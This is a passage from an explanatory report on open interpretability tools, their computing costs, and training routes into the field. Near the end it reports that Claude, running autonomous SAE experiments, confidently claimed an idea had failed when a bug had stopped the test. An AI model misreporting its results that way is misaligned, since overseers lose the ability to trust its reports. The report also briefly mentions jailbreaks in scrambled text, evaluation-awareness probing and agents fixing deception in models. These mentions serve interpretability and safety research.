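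Their other case study used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph showed separate features for basketball and for Spanish text. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original strength during generation, Gemma switched to English and produced "basket for the Boston Celtics". Jordan never played for the Celtics, but the language changed and the sport stayed the same, as expected from the graph.

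Both case studies reproduce findings that Anthropic made in its own models, so they are good evidence that the free software works. They are weaker evidence about how Gemma normally answers, because the steering was so strong. But the intermediate step does seem to be common. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes an automatic method that found a group of features for this step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

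### How circuit-tracer builds the graph

Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the free library, circuit-tracer, two months later. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, connected it to the website.

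The software first replaces each MLP with a transcoder, but the replacement is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues tried it on a small 18-layer model, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. For a given prompt, however, the software can calculate exactly what the transcoders got wrong and add it back as "error nodes", so that the corrected version gives the same output as the original model.

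Next, the software freezes the other parts of the model that are not simple weighted sums. It records how much attention each token paid to each earlier one on this prompt, and how much the model rescaled each activation, and treats these amounts as constants. The direct influences on a feature then simply add up:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The influence of an earlier node *s* on a feature *t* is the node's strength, *a*<sub>s</sub>, times a connection weight, *w*<sub>s→t</sub>, as in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues. Here the weight also depends on the prompt, because it includes paths through the frozen attention. Feature *t* fires if the sum of all the influences on it, *h*<sub>t</sub>, passes its threshold.

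Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" has a threshold of 3. A "Texas" feature with strength 6 and weight 0.5 contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3. A "capital" feature contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the shortcut from "Dallas" contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The total is 5, so the feature fires. Without "Texas", the total would be 2, so the feature would not fire.

The software finds all the connections into a feature with one backward pass, the operation used in training to calculate how each part of a network affected the result. An older method turned off the active features one at a time and reran the model for each, which took a lot of computation even for small models.

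Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the last step is to prune the graph. The software ranks nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the answer and removes the least influential. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, a pruning threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, and the default of 0.8 left 55. The smaller graph is easier to read but accounts for less of the input to the important nodes. Its completeness score, which measures this, was 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the larger graph.

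### What the graph leaves out

Because the software freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

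OpenMOSS, the project behind Llama Scope, has provided a partial remedy. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could now include attention in graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. The new attention nodes come with lists of the features that made the model attend from one word to another.

Error nodes also limit what a graph can show, because nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average replacement score of 0.53 for simplified graphs of two capital-city prompts, so only about half of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from errors. The problem is worse with unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost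 all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Safety researchers will often run into this problem, since many jailbreaks rely on strange text.

A feature that stays off does not appear in the graph by default, even if its inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To find out why the model made up an answer, a researcher would have to add the "can't answer" features to the graph by hand and work out why they were off.

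Each graph also describes a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. They also found that transcoders can "shatter" larger patterns. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, while attribution graphs for the same task show what looks like a lookup table.

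Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections that do appear in the graph by turning features off in the real model. The influence between features in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. When they changed features in both the real model and its replacement, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but steering is still needed to test them.

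Circuit tracing may not require transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. If the method works widely, people could trace circuits in models that have no trained transcoders.

### SAELens, NNsight and interp-engine

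People who need more than the website offers can write their own code. They can train and run SAEs with SAELens, which Decode also maintains. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) points to guides for training small SAEs on synthetic data. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the features and can count how many the SAE recovers. A benchmark with 16,000 synthetic features followed in April 2026.

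NNsight is a library for reading and changing a model's activations. It comes from the National Deep Inference Facility (NDIF), which also has a remote cluster that can run models for people who lack the hardware. As of their November 2025 paper, Hanna and colleagues were still working on letting circuit-tracer users run experiments on the cluster. By January 2026, NNsight had made circuit-tracer compatible with any model in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, as long as the user writes a short mapping and has transcoders for the model. The change allowed Neuronpedia to offer graphs for Gemma 3.

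In August 2026, Decode released interp-engine, which now runs the models on Neuronpedia and which others can also use. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens, interp-engine finished about seven times sooner and gave the same output. It offers 34 standard points for reading or changing a model. Their names stay the same across model designs, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on a new model with less rewriting. It also has a calculator that suggests which graphics card to rent. Decode checked interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models against other software and found errors in some of that software.

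For people who only use the browser, the extra speed means that Neuronpedia can host larger models and accept longer texts.

### One small team

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. For a time it was a game in which players explained neurons. In early 2024 Lin added Joseph Bloom's new GPT-2 dictionaries, and under Bloom's direction the site replaced the game with tools for SAE researchers. At that point Lin was working on it full-time, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work.

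Neuronpedia's team soon could not keep up with demand, and Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, describes collaborations with researchers as "bottlenecked on our engineering resources". The team put most major changes on hold for two months to prepare the code for release. In March 2025 they published it with more than four terabytes of data from 11 models, including over 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. The licence allows anyone to copy and modify the site. By August 2025, users had made over 7,000 attribution graphs there. In November 2026 the site returned to its original subject, neurons, with 8.6 million of them from nine models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

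The site lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (another AI safety fund), Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Decode also accepts public donations.

Anthropic is therefore both a funder and a major supplier. Of the nine releases featured on the home page, five come from Anthropic or its fellows and two from Google DeepMind. There are innocent reasons for this, since Anthropic has published many such tools and helped Decode build some of them into the site. Neuronpedia also hosts work that reflects poorly on SAEs, its main subject, including AxBench, a Stanford benchmark on which simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. Still, newcomers are most likely to try whatever is on the home page, so the few people who choose what to feature can influence what outsiders study.

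Relying on a small team also causes delays. In June 2025 Lin apologised for a backlog of unreviewed code contributions. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, but at the end of January some of its feature pages and labels were still missing from Neuronpedia. People who depended on the browser had to wait for them, even though anyone with their own hardware could already use the dictionaries.

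The open code and data make it unlikely that the work would be lost if Decode ran out of money. A university or company could host a copy if it paid for servers to run the models. Until one did, people without hardware could still read the downloaded data but would lose live tests, steering and new graphs.

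## How much computing do the releases save, and what still costs money?

Research with a dictionary has three costs: training the dictionary, running the model it belongs to, and running experiments with both. Downloading a free dictionary removes only the training cost. That may save a few hundred dollars for a researcher who needs a single layer, but it saves more than most universities would spend on one project if the researcher needs every layer of a large model.

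People without their own hardware usually rent graphics cards by the hour. On 28 November 2026, the average hourly price was $2.95 for the H100, a common data-centre card, and $9.52 for the newer B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). What a customer pays can differ a lot from the average. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals ran at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Older cards are far cheaper. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the L4 from about 14 cents an hour and the V100 from about 5 cents, though its listings include spot capacity, which a provider can take back at short notice. It is hard to say where prices are heading, because EconoTimes recorded weekly rises for most cards in late November,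 while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The estimates below use $2.95 an hour for an H100.

### Where the training bill comes from

The size of a dictionary follows from two numbers. Each activation in Gemma 3 27B is a list of 5,376 numbers, and the larger of the two dictionary sizes that McDougall and colleagues trained for every layer has 262,144 features. The encoder and the decoder each need one weight for every combination of a number and a feature:

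$$2 \times 5{,}376 \times 262{,}144 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion weights}$$

The thresholds and constants add only about half a million more.

The activations used for training take up much more space than the dictionary. For one billion tokens at one site, with two bytes for each number, the total is

$$10^9 \times 5{,}376 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 10.8 \text{ terabytes}$$

Google used more tokens and more bytes per number for the first Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues trained most dictionaries on 4 or 8 billion tokens and stored each number in four bytes. Eight billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B took up about 110 terabytes. The total was about 22 petabytes for three sites in every layer of two models, plus some extras.

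The computing can be estimated in the same way. As a rule of thumb, training a network takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running one takes two. Training the SAE above therefore takes about 17 billion operations per token. Producing the activations it trains on takes more, about 27 billion operations per token, because Gemma 3 27B has to be run as far as its middle layer.

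An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. At that rate, training a dictionary for the middle layer would take about 30 hours and cost about $90 on one billion tokens, or about 245 hours and $720 on eight billion. These estimates assume that the code is efficient and the first attempt works, so a beginner would probably pay more.

Lieberum and colleagues measured eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processing a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds while training an SAE with about 131,000 features. At that speed, training one such SAE on eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, takes the eight chips about a day, not counting the computing needed to produce the activations.

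Training one dictionary is affordable, but Google trained more than 2,000. Lieberum and colleagues say this used over 20% as much computing as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A fifth of that would take about 44,000 hours on an H100 and cost about $130,000 today, not counting storage, failed experiments and salaries.

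Gemma Scope 2 was larger still. McDougall and colleagues' announcement reports about 110 petabytes of stored data. The SAEs for the 27B model alone account for about a trillion of the suite's trained parameters. The model has 62 layers with three sites each, and Google trained the larger SAE at two levels of sparsity for every site. That makes 372 SAEs with close to 2.8 billion weights each. The SAEs for smaller models, the transcoders and the versions for chat models add more parameters.

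Dictionaries that span several layers take even more computing to train. A cross-layer transcoder for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B connects 351 pairs of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the work by starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. They also skipped the calculations for inactive features, so the number of operations grew roughly in line with the number of layers instead of its square. The weights still took up so much memory that the researchers had to divide them among many chips.

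### Could outsiders have trained these themselves?

Lieberum and colleagues, who built a comprehensive suite of SAEs, wrote that the high cost of doing so limits research outside industry. This is convincing for a whole suite, but less so for single layers, which outsiders do train. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs by Adam Karvonen for four Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and one by Bartosz Cywiński for Olmo 3 32B. Each covers one middle layer.

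Outsiders can also avoid storing activations, and those on a small budget are probably better off using each activation once and discarding it. Google kept its activations because, by its own calculations, storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than producing them again once. For people who rent everything, storage may cost more than producing them again. Producing a billion activations at the middle layer of Gemma 3 27B would cost about $55, or $5 per terabyte, and a month of cloud storage usually costs more than that. Stored activations also have to reach the chips quickly. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gigabyte a second to train a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays.

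The releases save more for someone who wants to follow a computation through a whole model, which requires a dictionary at every layer. Training one SAE of this size on the residual stream at each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers would cost about $5,600, at $90 each, if the researcher repeated the whole procedure for every layer. Training them all on the same pass through the model would cost less but require many more GPUs at once. A free suite also spares its users some experimenting with the settings to get good results at every layer.

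### Jacobian lenses

A Jacobian lens takes less computing to make than a dictionary because it needs only a fixed, fairly small number of prompts. For each prompt, the software works backwards through the model once for every number in the activation, but it can run several of these passes at a time, and each pass gives results for all layers.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's post about the costs, reports that fitting a lens for GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, took 40 minutes with 100 prompts and about 6.7 hours with 1,000 on one L4 card. At GPUTable's lowest price, those runs cost 9 cents and 90 cents. Models of this size don't require a rented card. *The Jacobian lens*, a web tutorial, includes a lens for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters that was fitted on a laptop in about 11 hours.

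*Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online demonstration, reports that about 100 prompts are enough for a useful first lens, while the released lenses use 1,000. It also reports that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so using 1,000 takes ten times as much computing and removes about two-thirds of the error. Early layers need more prompts to reach the same accuracy. The error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20, so matching layer 20's accuracy would take roughly 16 times as many prompts.

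The work per prompt grows with the number of parameters and the length of the activation. By the engineer's formula, Gemma 3 27B needs about 400 times as many operations as GPT-2 Medium. The work for 1,000 prompts on Gemma would cost about $70 on an H100 at 40% of its top speed, or $225 at the 12% the engineer's run achieved. These figures are rough because the engineer tested the formula only on GPT-2 Medium.

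The difficulty with the largest models is fitting them into memory. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* offers a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up nearly 500 gigabytes, which is too much for five H100s.

### Natural language autoencoders

NLAs are the most expensive of the three, mainly because of the reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100s for Gemma 3 27B. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700, not counting the warm start.

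An outsider, ceselder, used a similar amount of computing to make an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B as part of MATS research. Each training step used six B200s for about 440 seconds, so 600 steps add up to 440 GPU-hours. This would cost about $4,200 at the average B200 price, or $1,350 at the cheapest rate on GPUTable.

Most of the improvement came early. The share of variance explained rose from 53% to 66% in the first ten steps, reached 73% after 100 and was still below 78% after 590. Stopping at 100 steps would have kept four-fifths of the gain for about $700. It is unclear how much the extra steps improved the descriptions for a human reader.

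NLAs for small models cost very little. In *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, AlexWortega's larger expense was about $22 for warm-start descriptions written by DeepSeek's model. The reinforcement learning took five hours on an old V100 card in one version and 33 minutes in another, and raised the score only slightly, from 0.353 to 0.382 and 0.362. Runs with the standard reward scored higher, at about 0.40, but only because the verbalizer had begun to fill in the same template for every activation, which made the text useless. AlexWortega made seven runs in all, so a budget based on the price of one successful run would probably be too small.

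A released NLA can make the next one cheaper. The cost of reproducing Anthropic's NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B had been a concern, but *Exploring Generalization in NLA's* used Anthropic's released model to write the warm-start descriptions instead of paying for a commercial one. The new NLA was trained on layer 20, but its descriptions also carried information about specific texts at layers 10 to 25. If this is true of other models, a researcher could cover most of a model with two or three NLAs.

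| Artifact | Computing | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, GPT-2 Medium, 100 prompts | 40 minutes on an L4 | $0.10 |
| Jacobian lens, GPT-2 Medium, 1,000 prompts | 6.7 hours on an L4 | $1 |
| SAE, one layer of Qwen 3.5 9B (Kroonen AI) | 4 hours on a consumer card | Under $1 |
| NLA, Qwen3 1.7B (AlexWortega) | 0.5 to 5 hours on a V100 for reinforcement learning | Under $1, plus $22 for descriptions |
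| Jacobian lens, Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 prompts (estimate) | 23 to 76 hours on an H100 | $70 to $225 |
| SAE, middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, 1 to 8 billion tokens (estimate) | 30 to 245 hours on an H100 | $90 to $720 |
| NLA, Gemma 3 27B (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 576 H100-hours for reinforcement learning | $1,700 |
| NLA, Qwen 3.6 27B (ceselder) | 440 B200-hours for reinforcement learning | $1,350 to $4,200 |
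| Gemma Scope, whole suite (estimate) | At least 44,000 H100-hours | $130,000 or more |

The cheapest entries use the lowest listed prices. A reliable machine might cost several times as much, but the difference hardly matters when the total is under a dollar.

### Running the model

Anyone running their own experiments with a free dictionary needs a graphics card with enough memory for the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. Gemma 3 27B takes 54 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte H100, while Llama 3.3 70B takes 140 gigabytes and needs two H100s. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one rental company's October prices as $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $0.97 for an L40S. The L40S has 48 gigabytes, enough for most models of up to 20 billion parameters, and renting it for 100 hours would cost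 $97.

The dictionaries also need memory. One SAE with 262,144 features takes up 5.6 gigabytes and fits easily beside Gemma 3 27B on an H100. A set covering all 62 layers would take nearly 350 gigabytes, more than six times as much as the model. A set with 16,384 features per layer needs only about 22 gigabytes, which would just fit beside the model but leave almost no memory for the experiment. The choice between coarse and detailed dictionaries therefore depends partly on budget.

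Once the model is running, simple measurements are cheap. Running ten million tokens through Gemma 3 27B on an H100 would take less than half an hour and cost about a dollar. A lens requires additional computing, depending on how many words and layers it covers. On GPT-2 Medium, scoring every word in the vocabulary at one layer adds 17% to the model's own computing, and doing so at all 24 layers adds about four times the original amount. Scoring only 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 2%.

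NLAs are much slower to use. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript generates about 500 times as much text as the transcript itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, even with Anthropic's resources.

Labeling features also costs money. AlexWortega paid $22 for roughly 44,000 short descriptions, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, the 50 million labels that Neuronpedia gives away would cost about $25,000. The actual cost is probably higher, because a model has to process many passages to label a feature.

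### What is free, and where it stops

People can do much of this work for free, on Neuronpedia and elsewhere. *Jacobian Lens*, a folder on Hugging Face, holds ready-made lenses under the permissive MIT licence, so most users don't need to fit their own. Google DeepMind's tutorial for Gemma Scope 2 runs in Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser.

Usage limits depend on how expensive each tool is to run. Neuronpedia provides two of Anthropic's four NLAs, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, through an API. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, a 10,000-token transcript would take a little over five hours.

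Whether this is enough depends on the study. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude suspected that it was being evaluated, they read 50 tokens from each response. Someone who copied this design on Gemma would need four requests per response and could process 30 responses an hour. That is enough for a case study or a pilot, but a comparison of 3,000 responses would take more than four days of continuous requests. Researchers can email Neuronpedia to ask for a higher limit.

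Free services also offer only a fixed list of models. Many safety experiments start by training a model to have a hidden goal or bad habit, and researchers have to find their own GPU to run the altered model. The free artifacts may still help, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their NLAs work well on differently fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

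Free computing for making new artifacts is harder to get. *Jacobian Lens Playground* runs on ZeroGPU, a Hugging Face service that lends graphics cards for short tasks, but reports that fitting a lens takes too long for this service and requires a separate job. An Anthropic fellowship provides more support, with roughly $15,000 a month for computing, which would pay for nearly nine training runs like the one for the Gemma 3 27B NLA.

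### What a given budget can buy

Projects that use existing artifacts on small or hosted models are now almost free. Someone with a laptop can browse features, trace an answer, steer a model, fit a lens to a model with under a billion parameters, or analyse millions of published labels. Training an SAE for one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model costs a few dollars if the first run works.

A few hundred dollars pays for sustained experiments on a model of around 27 billion parameters, or for training a new lens or single-layer SAE on one. A determined hobbyist can afford this, and most university departments can afford it easily. The released suites make the biggest practical difference to individuals at this budget level, because they can spend all their money on experiments instead of using most of it to train an SAE.

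An NLA for a model of that size costs thousands of dollars, including failed runs, so it calls for a small grant or a fellowship. A full suite for a new family of models needs an institution that can pay a six-figure bill, manage petabytes of data and keep many chips supplied with that data for weeks. Outsiders who want to study a new model layer by layer will usually have to wait until a company or a well-funded academic group decides to build a suite for it.

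## Do tutorials, courses and AI assistants make newcomers into researchers?

Free dictionaries and cheap computing don't much help people who don't know how to run an experiment. A newcomer has to program well enough to read and change a model's activations, understand what tools such as SAEs can show, and choose a question worth answering. Free courses teach programming and tools fairly directly, but people mostly learn to choose questions by doing research. AI assistants can now write much of the code that the courses teach people to write.

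### ARENA's exercises and Nanda's guides

A common starting point is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs a five-week course in London and publishes its exercises online for free. Learners build a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, from basic parts, then look for circuits, which are groups of components that do a job together. In one exercise, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and learners work out which parts of the attention sublayers carry the right name to the end of the sentence. Other exercises cover superposition and SAEs.

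In early 2026 ARENA made its largest expansion so far, adding exercises on attribution graphs, linear probes (simple classifiers that check whether activations contain a given piece of information) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Some of the same people make both the tools and the lessons. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and wrote much of the new material, is also the first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper.

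Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has written several free guides for beginners. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) lists possible projects and rates their difficulty. In *How To Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda advises people to spend no more than about a month on the basics, then do small projects of one to five days before trying research sprints of one to two weeks. The order depends on how fast feedback arrives, since a learner finds out within minutes whether some code runs but may need months to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

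### What ARENA's participants report

ARENA surveys its London participants before and after the course. The ratings below are averages out of ten.

| Cohort | Applicants | Participants | Enjoyment | Own interpretability skill, before and after | Confirmed AI safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (September 2025) | About 280 | 27 | 8.9 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4 |
| 7.0 (January 2026) | About 370 | 29 | 9.7 | 3.7 to 7.0 | None reported |
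| 8.0 (May 2026) | 571 | 26 | 8.8 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 6, all arranged before the course |

Participants clearly liked the course and felt they had learned a lot. Their ratings on specific tasks rose even more. In the 8.0 cohort, for example, confidence in finding circuits went from 4.3 to 7.9. But ARENA measures learning through self-ratings, which could be biased in either direction. ARENA reported that some 6.0 participants said the course had shown them how much they hadn't known at the start, so their first ratings were too high and the measured gain was too small. Others may have rated themselves generously on the last day of a course they had enjoyed.

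The job figures are weak evidence that the course leads to jobs. All six people with jobs in the 8.0 cohort had their offers before the course began. Across the two 2026 cohorts, three of 55 participants were in a hiring process as a direct result of attending. However, the surveys took place on the last day, so they missed anyone who found a job later.

ARENA also picks people who are likely to do well. It selected 35 of the 571 applicants for its 8.0 course, using a coding test and interviews, though it also gives the number of offers as 30. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight were already doing AI safety work or fellowships. ARENA acknowledges that it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

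The 8.0 participants estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks instead of five. One of them thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than the speed. For the interpretability week, the average estimate of self-study time fell from 3.5 weeks in the 6.0 cohort to 2.4 in the 8.0 cohort. AI assistants may have made it easier to learn alone, but the cause is unclear because the 8.0 cohort also included more academics, and some participants got through only about half of that week's material.

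### A course on Saturdays

Many people with jobs or families can't spend five weeks in London. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught part of the ARENA curriculum in Sydney and Melbourne over 14 weeks in 2025. Participants met every Saturday to program in pairs, with a remote teaching assistant, and studied for about three and a half hours during the week. The organisers chose 21 of 46 applicants without interviewing them, and 19 finished. TARA cost about 900 Australian dollars per person, though volunteers did much of the organising and the venues were free.

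The 19 people who finished TARA put their chances of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them said 30% or lower. TARA's completion rate was 90%, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the program's effect, because the estimates were for the full curriculum. TARA left out reinforcement learning, and people could pass by attending ten of the 14 sessions and presenting a project. Still, regular meetings and a partner probably help people finish. TARA's $150 deposit, which finishers got back with an extra $15, might help too. Groups in other cities could copy all of this cheaply.

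One participant got a place in a research programme, and three found part-time AI safety roles through their projects. The course cost under 19,000 Australian dollars in total, so this is a good result if those people would not have found the roles without it.

### Where MATS alumni go

The MATS research placements come later in a typical career than ARENA and are about as selective. Around 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former participants answered a voluntary survey, and MATS has published figures by cohort for 106 of them. Based on those figures, about 64% had published at least once since the programme. The share was 33% in the newest cohort, which had had little time to publish.

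The figures on employers are harder to believe. They imply that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. These percentages can both be right only if at least three-quarters of respondents belong in both categories. MATS's own summary gives a lower share for AI safety organisations, from 50% to "80%+" depending on the cohort.

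When asked how MATS had helped, survey respondents most often named research or technical skill (32), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered most, even though skill was the most common single answer. That conclusion makes sense if the other three answers are combined, for a total of 75 mentions. But respondents could choose more than one answer, so those mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people.

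If credentials matter this much, free tutorials solve only part of a newcomer's problem, because someone who works through them alone can gain the skills but not a mentor's reference.

### People who only use the free material

None of these programmes has a comparison group. People who win places on selective courses would probably have done better than most without them, and participants who answer voluntary surveys have often done better than those who don't. Almost no public data exist on people who use only the free online exercises. They would be the best test of whether free teaching opens up the field, and they may far outnumber the 30 or so people who attend each London course.

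ARENA could fill some of this gap. It launched a new website for its exercises in 2026 and plans to add user accounts and progress trackers. With those it could record how many people start each chapter, where they stop and how many finish. It would also need to contact users a year later, including those who gave up, and ask what research they have done.

Measuring the effect of the London course itself would require comparing people who took it with similar people who didn't. ARENA could choose by lottery among similarly qualified applicants and follow both groups. Even without a lottery, it could check how many of the more than 500 people it rejected for the 8.0 course became researchers. If many did so using the free exercises, the course may mainly speed up people who would have succeeded anyway.

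### Claude improves a sparse autoencoder

Starting a research project has become much easier since ARENA wrote its first exercises. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues wrote that starting one often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Zach Goldfine, for example, was still learning from ARENA's material when he released software that helps AI agents replicate published papers.

David Chanin, who maintains the SAELens library, went further and let an AI model choose the experiments. The task was to improve SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark with 16,000 synthetic features. The main score measures how well an SAE detects them:

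$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of an SAE feature's activations that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true feature's appearances that the SAE feature detects. The best SAE in the original tests, a Matryoshka SAE, scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the right answers scored 0.97.

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a file of instructions and leaving it to run overnight. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. A training run took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The score was 0.95 by morning and reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin.

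Five changes produced the gain. Two were Claude's own ideas, and the other three came from Chanin or from options already in Chanin's code. Claude based its best idea on a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. An ordinary encoder scores every feature once and keeps the strongest. Claude's version then rebuilds the activation from those features, passes the error back through the encoder, and uses the result to correct the scores before choosing again:

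$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here **h** is the list of initial scores and **h**′ is the corrected list. The earlier toy activation (3, 4) has scores of 3, 4 and 5 on the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder keeps two features, it first keeps the second and third directions, which rebuild (3, 8), so the error **x** − **x̂** is (0, −4). The correction changes the scores to 3, 2.8 and 4.04. The encoder now keeps the first and third directions, which rebuild about (5.4, 3.2), and the squared error falls from 16 to about 6.5.

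Claude also made a mistake that a beginner could easily have missed. In one round, a bug prevented the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. It also tended to keep refining its first successes, so Chanin had to push it to try something different.

Chanin has not shown that the improvements work on real language models, where the new encoder seemed to break at the 0.3 setting. Scores on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for real SAEs, are so noisy that properly testing a single change can cost over $1,000. Two of its measures sometimes gave opposite results, and Chanin concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should stop using both.

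The gain on the synthetic benchmark may be partly luck. One commenter warned that agents can try so many ideas that some will score well by chance, and Chanin agreed that this had probably happened here. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent can do a lot of competent work when it has a clear score to improve and quick feedback.

### Agents against researchers

A larger study found that agents can beat experienced researchers on problems of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three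 to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

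The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the expected best score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Luck probably inflated the agents' lead over the researchers, but it does not explain the whole improvement, because the agents' top methods also beat the original models for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

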